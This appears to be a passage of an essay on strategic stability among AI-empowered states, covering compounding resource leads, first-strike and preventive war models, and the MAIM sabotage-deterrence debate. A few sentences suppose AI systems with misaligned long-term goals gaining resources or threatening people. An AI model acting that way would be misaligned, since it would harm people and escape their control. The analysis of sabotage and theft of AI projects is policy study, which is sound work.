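Being able to copy a rival's strategy protects large groups from small ones better than small groups from large ones, because a group with 1% of the resources cannot copy a strategy that takes 50%. To see the effect of size, suppose two sides start with 60% and 40% of all resources and compete for everything in each round. The contest formula, which is based on a ratio, gives each side's share after a round.

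| Larger side's share | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After 1 round | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| After 2 rounds | 53% | 60% | 84% |
| After 3 rounds | 51% | 60% | 96% |

Both sides keep their shares only if m is exactly 1. If m is higher, returns increase with size, and the smaller side gradually loses nearly everything, even though its AI is just as good.

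A capability ceiling would remove only some of the other exceptions. It would remove differences in skill between AI systems, which matter because a group cannot copy a strategy that its AI cannot carry out. In a debate with Christiano, Wei Dai objected that people might also fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that people could ask their AI to gather useful resources and keep them in control, since the AI would know as much as its rivals about which resources were useful.

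That answer depends on the AI doing what its owners want, which a ceiling on ability would not guarantee. Christiano also worries that people might hand their resources to an AI with different goals because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

Groups would also still differ in patience. A group that cares mostly about the present will invest less and have less influence later. Christiano thinks this might give AI systems with long-term goals a one-time advantage without changing the basic argument. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value.

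A ceiling would not make both sides equally vulnerable to threats, either. An AI could threaten people in ways they could not threaten it, because people need food, clean air and a narrow range of temperatures, and software does not.

### How a temporary lead becomes permanent

Timing creates another exception, because a follower can copy the strategy of claiming unowned resources only while some are left. Suppose two countries have equal stocks of robots and factories and use them to build more, a process sometimes called an industrial explosion. One country starts four months earlier, but both stocks double at the same rate until they have claimed all the available energy.

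The country that started earlier ends up with 56% of the energy if each doubling takes a year, and 94% if each takes a month. By then, the follower may have equally good technology but nothing left to expand into.

Forethought estimates that soon after AI can do all the work people do, physical capital would take about a year to double. For comparison, American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. If all of that output had been new factories and machines, their capital would have doubled in about two years. Much faster growth may eventually be possible, since fruit fly populations can double in days.

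The largest unclaimed resource is the sunlight that misses the Earth, which is nearly all of it. Forethought imagines that AI has raised the United States to 90% of world output. Once the country reached the limits of technology, it would stop growing and others would catch up, unless it had already claimed 90% of the solar system's energy. In that case its share of output would become permanent, because other countries could match its technology but not its energy supply.

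Forethought is unsure whether a country with a smaller lead, such as 60% of world output, could take more than 90% of the energy. Other countries would have a strong reason to stop it if they saw this coming.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might get far ahead through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Forethought expects growth to accelerate once AI can do all physical and mental work, because countries could then turn output into more labour. If larger economies also grow faster, the largest one eventually produces almost all of the world's output.

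Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies together already produce that much.

The United States might also reach it alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. (Eight times a quarter is more than the whole, so the calculation presumably multiplies the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3.)

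No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips in particular depend on suppliers in many countries. But Forethought doubts that this would stop a determined leader. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. With output doubling every year or faster, the leader would also recover quickly.

Forethought considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. American AI would be most valuable if it worked with factories and workers worldwide, most of which are outside the United States. It might, for example, direct German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. Competition between American AI companies would make it hard to prevent them from selling such services abroad.

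Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. In the version it considers most likely, the United States and its allies act as a bloc and extend today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A reader of Forethought's essay expects secrets to be easier to keep once AI systems do all the research, because no employee would know anything worth leaking and no human spy could join the team. The reader thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

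A single company would find this much harder. Forethought supposes that a company has the only advanced AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. If each doubling took a year, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought considers it unlikely but plausible that a company could succeed.

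### When feedback from hardware is enough

In Sytsma's simulation of two economies, one with a head start, a lead in resources can also grow without self-improving AI or any closed-off resource. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. Having this advantage doesn't mean the leader can or wants to coerce anyone.

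In the model, AI can do any work a person can. The model tracks the gaps between the economies in technology quality, breadth of AI use, and amount of hardware. Better technology leads to wider use, which gives the leader experience that improves the technology further. The leader's extra income also pays for more hardware. But the follower's imitation and investment tend to close the gaps.

If hardware limits how much AI each side can use and investment responds quickly, two equations describe the main feedback. Let x be the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's technology level to the follower's, and let h be the same measure for hardware.

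- Rate of change of x = βh − ax
- Rate of change of h = μ(x + h) − bh

Here β is how much the leader learns from running more AI, and μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. The rates a and b describe how quickly the gaps would close by themselves. The lead grows without limit if

βμ > a(b − μ).

In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are 0.2 and μ is 0.1, so the lead grows if β is above 0.2. The leader can therefore extend its lead even while its technology steadily leaks to the follower.

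Between 39% and 62% of simulation runs produced a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. With a gap that large, a leader that spends a tenth of its income on hardware spends ten times the follower's entire income. Only 82 of these runs lacked self-reinforcing technology, and in 80 of them the main cause of the gap was reinvestment in hardware.

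A capability ceiling would weaken the hardware feedback, because experience cannot improve technology that is as good as it can be. If β falls to zero, the technology gap closes, and the hardware gap then shrinks as long as b exceeds μ. With the values above, a hardware lead of 100 to 1 would fall to 10 to 1 in about seven years. But b is positive only because followers can build more hardware, and they cannot do that if the leader has already claimed the energy they would need.

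Followers are also better able to stop a lead based on hardware than one based on self-reinforcing technology. Sytsma tested a package of measures, such as restrictions on chips and supply chains, that took effect once the leader's income was five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6% of the runs with it.

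### When weaker powers combine

Sytsma's model leaves out alliances, the usual defence against a power too strong for any one rival. Suppose a leader has 40 units of resources and three rivals have 20 each. If m is 2, the leader has an 80% chance of beating any one of them, but only a 31% chance against all three together. Near a ceiling, any advantage the leader's AI had over theirs would be too small to make up the difference.

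The threat of a coalition may be enough to restrain a leader, and a balance between coalitions can last a long time if each side's members see that they would lose alone. But coalitions fail in several circumstances.

Coalitions of rivals cannot outweigh a leader that already has more than half of all resources, and they can also form too late. If the leader's 40 units of resources double every month and the rivals' combined 60 double every two months, the leader overtakes them after about five weeks. A coalition that takes three months to organise would face a leader with nearly twice its resources and a 78% chance of winning. A leader that wins by a fast attack, or grows in secret, would leave rivals even less time.

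Coalition members may prefer to let others do the fighting. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz, and the next year he defeated Prussia at Jena. A leader can also buy off a member. If one of the three rivals in the example above changes sides, the leader's side has 60 units against 40, and its chance of winning rises from 31% to 69%.

Allies may not be able to combine all their resources, either. Their AI systems may be incompatible, or the allies may be unwilling to share secrets with countries that could later become rivals. If the three rivals could use only 80% of their resources together, they would have the equivalent of 48 units, and the leader's chance would rise to 41%.

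Coalitions can also seek dominance themselves, as in the American-led bloc that Forethought describes. Its members would have some reason to hold back, because they might be the next to fall behind. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought doubts that this fear would always stop them. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

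## Are equally matched AI powers tempted to strike first?

Equally matched AI powers have a reason to strike first if the side that attacks first is much more likely to win and would lose little by fighting. Equality doesn't remove this reason, since two equally skilled duelists may each want to fire first. It does weaken another motive for war, the leading power's wish to attack before its rivals catch up.

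A country attacks pre-emptively if it expects to be attacked very soon, and preventively if it expects to be relatively weaker later. Once all rivals have reached a capability ceiling, none of them falls behind in AI by waiting, so the preventive motive fades. The pre-emptive motive can be as strong at the ceiling as below it.

### The burglar downstairs

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wants. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition) begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot, and so on.

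In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack h, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to surprise −h. Each side also has some chance P of attacking when it shouldn't, for example by mistake. A side that waits can expect (1 − P) − Ph, and a side that attacks can expect (1 − P)h. Waiting is therefore better if

P < 1 − h.

If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, the limit on each side's chance of attacking irrationally is 50%. When both chances are 49%, neither side attacks on purpose. Fears about the other side's fears don't make an attack more likely, because each side can work out that the other has no good reason to attack. If one side's chance rises to 51%, both sides attack on purpose. If a successful surprise attack is worth 95% as much as peace, the limit falls to 5%.

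When two sides rely on imperfect warning systems, each side's fear can increase the other's. A country that is more afraid of attack will react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack after a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same. For example, if each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 1% plus half of the other side's chance, both chances settle at 2%. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, they settle at 10%.

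An agreement to be less quick to fire would help both sides, but Schelling points out that neither could check whether the other was keeping it. A country can see its rival's radar stations, but not how much evidence the rival's commanders will want before they fire. He suggests that the richer side might even pay to improve the other's warning system.

### When no peaceful division will hold

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon compares rival states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, as it might in business, because a gunslinger who is killed cannot punish the betrayal.

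Suppose countries A and B are dividing something worth 1, and A's share is x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p_f when it strikes first and p_s when it strikes second. War costs them c_A and c_B. A prefers its share to attacking if

x ≥ p_f − c_A.

B wins with probability 1 − p_s when it strikes first, so B prefers peace if 1 − x ≥ 1 − p_s − c_B, which means

x ≤ p_s + c_B.

A share that satisfies both conditions exists only if

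p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B.

The left side is the gain from striking first, and the right side is the combined cost of war. The table uses chances of 0.7 and 0.3, so the gain is 0.4.

| Cost of war to each side | Least that A will accept | Most that B will let A have | Peaceful division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | A gets 45% to 55% |

The two countries are equally matched in both rows, since either has a 70% chance of winning if it strikes first. Even in the first row, both would prefer an equal split to a war that they start simultaneously, which would be worth only 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 to each. But either could get 0.55 by attacking alone, so neither can trust the other to honour the split.

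The advantage of striking first creates this danger only if it improves the attacker's odds of winning. If it only reduced the attacker's losses, both sides could still accept some peaceful division, though the range would be narrower. Weapons that make total defeat more likely can even discourage war among states that care most about survival.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage more plausibly narrows the range of workable agreements, making other disputes harder to settle.

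### A leader that expects to lose its lead

Preventive motives seem to have been more common. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor as saying that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, for example, German leaders were willing to risk war partly because they feared Russia's growing power.

A declining leader may attack even if it is sure its rival will never attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once the rival is stronger. The rival could promise to be moderate, but nobody could enforce the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

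Suppose two powers share benefits worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefits 10% less than this year's, so all current and future benefits are together worth 10. War would destroy a fifth of that value. The leader has a 70% chance of winning today, so attacking is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 to the leader.

By next year, the leader's chance will have fallen to 30%. The follower can offer the leader all of this year's benefits, worth 1, to keep the peace. But from next year the follower could get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year by fighting, so it won't settle for less. That leaves the leader at most 0.44 a year, worth 3.96 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 4.96 to the leader, so it attacks.

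If the same decline took ten years, waiting could be worth up to about 7.5, because the follower would be weak enough to accept a small share for several years. This is why Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, concludes that the shifts in power that lead to war are large and rapid. In his model, a very patient leader attacks if

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the coming fall in its chance of winning and d is the fraction of the benefits that war would destroy.

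A ceiling makes the lead shrink quickly until the leader has little of it left to lose. The table applies Powell's condition to the S-curve used earlier, with a follower four months behind. It assumes that equal capability gives each side a 50% chance of winning and that each 0.04 of capability gap adds 10 percentage points to the leader's chance.

| Years after the curve's midpoint | Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning | Fall still to come | Leader attacks if war would destroy less than |
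|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 90% | 40 points | 29% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 72% | 22 points | 18% |
| 2 | 0.016 | 54% | 4 points | 4% |
| 3 | 0.002 | 51% | Under 1 point | Under 1% |

The motive to strike preventively is strongest when the gap between rivals is widest, and nearly vanishes within three years. The period before rivals reach a capability ceiling may therefore be more dangerous than the period after. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems.

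Before the midpoint, the follower loses ground. In this example, its chance of winning falls from about 48% to 10% in two years, so it may want to attack, or to sabotage the leader's data centres, while it still can. A follower confident of catching up at the ceiling has a reason to wait, but only if it expects to survive until then.

The plateau is safer only if striking first brings little advantage. Powell shows that pre-emptive and preventive wars both arise from shifts in power. A country that talks rather than attacks gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival at once, even if neither side's AI ever improves again. Equality alone therefore gives no protection. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, too, an attack that is faster than the defence can succeed without any head start.

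Powell also describes how a stable balance can break down. Suppose two equal powers each receive 50 units a year but must spend 15 on weapons to deter each other, leaving 35. If war would destroy a fifth of the total and the winner would no longer need the weapons, fighting gives each side an even chance at 80 units a year, or 40 on average, so both may prefer one war to an endless arms race.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

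When two sides are nearly equal, both can easily believe they are ahead. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's odds of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't correct the Russians because they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

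AI companies and governments face a similar difficulty, because their best models may be secret. Suppose two powers each have a 50% chance of winning a war, but each believes its own chance is 65%. If each would lose the equivalent of 10% of what they are dividing by fighting, each demands at least 55%, and no division can satisfy both. If the loss would be 20%, each would accept 45%, so an even split would satisfy both. Uncertainty can also restrain the leading power by making it doubt that it is ahead.

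Two sides that agree about who would win may still go to war, because each may misjudge how much the other is willing to suffer. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German government already expected "some blustering" from St Petersburg.

Doubts about the ceiling can restore the motive for a preventive attack. Even confident experts can be wrong about a ceiling, as many computer scientists were about matrix multiplication. If AI progress stalls for a few years, a government may suspect that its rival is secretly close to a breakthrough and attack before the balance changes. A leader that wrongly expects to stay ahead has less reason to attack, but a follower that shares this expectation has more.

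Relative power can also keep shifting after AI systems stop improving. A country that builds chip factories and power stations twice as fast as its rival is still gaining on it, so a capability ceiling removes only one cause of preventive war.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

The offence-defence balance describes how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that this balance can change direction as both sides invest more, although people often treat it as a fixed property of a technology.

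Their model of hacking starts with a piece of software that has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and repairs D. The expected number that only the attacker finds is

A × (N − D)/N.

For software with 100 flaws, equal investment by both sides gives these results:

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker finds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
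| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More investment helps the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for invasions. With small armies, the defender leaves parts of its border thinly held, and the attacker can concentrate its troops there. Once the armies are large enough, the defender can fill the whole border, and the attacker has no room to mass the much larger force needed to break through at any one point.

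AI acts like a large increase in investment, because it makes searching for flaws much cheaper. In the model, two rivals improving at the same pace would therefore pass through a period that favours attack before one that favours defence. The first period might be short if their systems tend to find the same flaws, but defenders would also have to repair old flaws at least as fast as they add new ones.

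Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the repair. This delay made GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox possible, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves it out. Better AI may therefore help attackers for longer than their model suggests, unless defenders learn to distribute repairs much faster.

Improving defences may also make states worse off before making them better off, if it first reduces a very strong attack advantage to a moderate one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because they have to pay for large forces to deter each other and any wars they fight are large. When attack has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly.

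Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. If each interceptor stops its missile 90% of the time, an average of one missile gets through when 10 are fired, and 100 when 1,000 are fired. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fire enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would start to get in one another's way. For nuclear weapons, this might make a first strike less tempting, because the victim's surviving missiles could also get through.

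### AI and nuclear retaliation

The threat of nuclear retaliation changes Fearon's condition more than equality does. The gain from striking first is a difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1, the value his model gives to everything in dispute. If the two sides' combined losses from war would be greater than that, some peaceful division always exists. Most nuclear wars would cause far greater losses, unless the first strike destroyed the victim's weapons.

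In a later chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon, like Weisiger, doubts that even superintelligence could make a disarming strike reliable, because the attacker would depend on thousands of parts and procedures that it had never tested together.

The defender also has many countermeasures that don't require advanced AI. It could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move missile submarines into large lakes where enemy ships cannot follow. If the rival's missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the rival's country. Russia is developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

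In *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues are less sure that retaliation will remain secure. They imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, so that the next decade brings a century of advances. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them first went to sea, sensing technology would already be 50 years beyond what planners had expected at the time of that submarine's retirement.

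This is a scenario, not a forecast, and better sensor designs would not help until someone had built and deployed the sensors. But it shows how war could break out even between equally matched powers. If two powers both learned to find each other's submarines, they would still be equally matched, but each would gain much more by striking first than before. Fearon's countermeasures might restore the balance, although hiding nuclear weapons in a rival's cities would be unlikely to calm a crisis.

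In the same collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller stresses that a state may attack because it fears its rival is about to gain the ability to disarm it, even if no such ability is possible. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear during an intense crisis, the nuclear version of Schelling's burglar problem.

Hacking could make leaders more cautious. If two powers have penetrated each other's military networks, neither can be confident that its own weapons will work, and Fearon suggests this could be a mild force for peace. But if only one could clear out intruders while disabling its rival's communications, it would find attacking much easier, at least for a while.

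### Bargaining, speed and third parties

Rivals that could measure each other's AI would have less to disagree about, and could agree to limits that would prevent a sudden shift in power. But inspection is difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, note that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. A country may also become easier to defeat if it reveals what it can do, as in Japan's case in 1904. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

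Pruet and colleagues say that AI with superhuman negotiation tactics could improve diplomacy. It might find compromises that people overlook, or predict more accurately how a war would end. But a skilled negotiator may also be better at bluffing, and skill cannot bind a country to a promise it will later profit from breaking. Better bargaining would therefore do more to prevent wars caused by misjudgement than wars caused by shifting power.

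A rising power can reduce the commitment problem by giving up part of its future strength, because its rival then doesn't have to rely on a promise that the strength won't be used. Fearon notes that when European powers gained territory, they sometimes let their rivals make gains too, to reduce the incentive for a preventive war. A follower in AI could similarly limit its own data centres, but this would help only if the leader could check that it had done so.

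Experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues warned that AI leaves leaders less time to decide. In Schelling's model of warning systems, a country that must respond sooner has to act on weaker evidence, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. But a country whose weapons would survive an attack can wait, so secure retaliation reduces the danger of mistaken attacks as well as deliberate ones. Secrecy can hide a dangerous breakthrough, but it also protects the submarines that make a first strike too risky.

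Additional powers make it harder for two rivals to relax. Each has to watch for attacks by the others, and a third party could provoke a war with an attack that seems to come from someone else. A cyberattack would suit this well because the victim may not be able to tell who launched it. Schelling argues that any two powers can still gain by making it less likely that they attack each other by mistake, just as two armed watchmen patrolling the same building can.

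A third power can also discourage deliberate attack, because war may leave the winner too weak to resist a rival that stayed out. This works only if winning weakens the attacker. If one power could disable another's AI within an hour and take over its computing resources, the attacker would be stronger than before when it faced the third power.

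## Could threats of sabotage keep rivals level?

Threats of sabotage could help keep rivals level, because even an attack that only delays the leader gives the others time to catch up. Such threats are less likely to make a determined state abandon superintelligence, and carrying them out could start a war.

The best-known proposal is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, set it out in March 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, in a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that its rivals could not rely on a promise not to do so, which is the commitment problem from the bargaining theory of war. The rivals would therefore threaten to disable that state's AI projects before the projects succeeded.

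Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to tell each other about these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside the data centres.

For the threat to work, a state has to see its rival's project, recognise that the project has crossed a line, be able to disable it, and keep the response from growing into a war. A state with an 80% chance of managing each of these would manage all four only 41% of the time.

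### Why this is not nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, a form of deterrence by punishment in which a state that suffers a nuclear attack destroys the attacker in return. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which discourages an action by making it likely to fail.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list the features that make nuclear deterrence stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would probably survive and reach their targets. Both sides understand all this, and the weapons don't launch themselves. They argue that most of these features are either missing or doubtful in AI development.

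Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that some of the features are irrelevant to MAIM. A state that disables a project before it succeeds doesn't have to survive an attack first, and the risk of sabotage can deter a rival even if nobody could trace the saboteur. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and hope it would hold for some years, until states could set up a more verifiable arrangement.

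Deterrence by denial has a weakness that deterrence by punishment lacks. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that halts its AI programme gives up roughly what it would lose to sabotage. It may therefore decide to continue and risk being sabotaged.

To see how reliable sabotage would have to be, suppose superintelligence is worth V to a state, the project costs K, and sabotage succeeds with probability s. If the state's rivals also impose a punishment P whenever their sabotage succeeds, they deter the project only if

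P > ((1 − s)V − K)/s.

The table assumes that the prize is worth 100 times the cost of the project.

| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Punishment needed, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|
| 99% | None |
| 90% | 10% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 50% | 98% |

The punishment would have to be even greater if the state expected a rival to win the race if it stayed out. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar argument without the numbers. It concludes that sabotage would probably only delay a project, so MAIM would have to rely on threats of wider attacks, which are more likely to escalate out of control.

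Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival. Threats could steer the rival away from the riskiest methods, and protecting its projects would take money and effort away from its research. If the rival also refused to negotiate, the others would have better grounds for stronger measures. These aims are more modest than deterrence and easier to achieve.

A formal model of the race to human-level AI suggests what the threat might add. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state considers a nuclear first strike only if the prize is worth at least

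(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of acting. If π is 10% and I is negligible, the prize has to be worth nine times the damage. In the AI race, by contrast, the expected damage from a catastrophe has no effect on the decision to go ahead, since a state that waits does nothing to make the catastrophe less likely. Sabotage would restore some of the missing deterrent, because its cost would fall on the state that went ahead and not on the one that waited.

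### Seeing the project and drawing the line

Satellites can photograph data centres, but they can't show what ideas researchers are testing inside. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had relied more on better algorithms than on computing power. A state that tracked only chips and buildings could miss such a breakthrough. It could also mistake a large order of chips for a bid for dominance when the buyer was planning an ordinary cloud service.

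False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a state's analysts recognise 90% of real bids for dominance and mistake 5% of other large AI projects for such bids. If one in 20 large projects is a real bid, just over half of the analysts' alarms are false.

Spying also helps a side catch up, since finding out how far a rival has come may reveal how it got there. Arnold worries that this would increase tension, but it would also tend to keep the two sides level.

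Even a state with perfect information would still need to know when to act. Hendrycks proposes a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people. MIRI objects that AI takes over research gradually, so a developer could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A model that improves at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, and developers can extend its abilities after training in ways they did not foresee. Even with access to study Anthropic's research, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress has sped up.

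David Abecassis, another critic, argues that the line may also come too late, because recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if they had inspections. They add that a vague deterrent can still work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

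However, a vague threat to retaliate if someone cuts off a country's electricity is easier to interpret than a vague threat against AI research, because everyone can tell when the power is out. Inspections would help, but MIRI considers the reasoning circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to watch. This would mean giving up, or at least delaying, some of the benefits of advanced AI.

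### Disabling the project

Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states can already cripple each other's leading AI projects. The biggest data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, doubts that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he points out that an attacker would face hundreds of targets and have poor intelligence about them. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could spread training across many sites, move it after an attack or rebuild what they had lost. If a state that doubles its chip stock every year lost half of it, the stock would return to its original size after a year, as long as the state's suppliers were still working.

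Software is harder to destroy. Developers save copies of a model during training, so corrupting it destroys only the work done since the last good copy. Once the model is finished, anyone with its weights and enough chips can run it elsewhere. Sabotage is therefore more likely to succeed before training ends than after.

Attempts to sabotage nuclear programmes have had mixed results. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Germany's programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Germany never built a bomb, but North Korea did. An essay from MIRI says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The essay also describes war games in which the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's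 AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but the essay's author had yet to see it stop either.

Delaying a leader may be enough for a rival that only wants to keep up, though it is a poor result for one that wants to prevent superintelligence. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and sabotage sets it back by two. With the length of tasks that AI can complete doubling every 3.6 months, the leader's advantage falls from 2.2 times to about 1.5 times. But if progress sped up until that length doubled every two weeks, the remaining two months would still give the leader an advantage of about 20 times. The saboteur would then have to erase almost the whole lead or attack repeatedly.

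Stealing the leading model would erase the lead at once. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model now, and see this as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. A commenter defending MAIM beneath their article counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. Theft is also less likely than a missile strike to start a war. But a thief who can't build the next model soon falls behind again.

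Better protection would not necessarily make the situation safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage by other means, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore want states to leave their projects somewhat vulnerable. Governments would find this hard to accept, since the same weaknesses would expose their AI to thieves and terrorists.

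### Keeping sabotage from becoming a war

A state can also try to deter sabotage. In 2018, the American government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat to attack American data centres would be a bluff. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a series of small attacks to show that a state is serious before it does anything drastic. But the target may not read the attacks this way, especially if it can't tell who carried them out.

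In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AI projects: protecting them, threatening retaliation, and reassuring rivals. The first two conflict with MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to attack. Reassurance is compatible with MAIM but hard to make convincing.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this difficulty as a game between a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and a rival that may attack to prevent it. The leader knows whether it would respect the rival's sovereignty, but the rival doesn't. The leader can try to prove its good intentions, for example by giving up something valuable immediately, giving it up in stages, or arranging to lose something if it breaks its word. A promise it could make and break without loss proves nothing, because a leader planning to dominate its rival would make it too.

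Without reassurance, both sides may turn to sabotage even though it harms them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. In the model, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but if the game is played only once, the two sides sabotage each other. Real states deal with each other repeatedly and can reward restraint, so this result is only a starting point for predicting what they would do.

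The model also doesn't support the hope that the threat of sabotage alone would be enough, because sabotage happens every time in Root's single game. Under MAIM, sabotage ideally never happens because everyone expects it.

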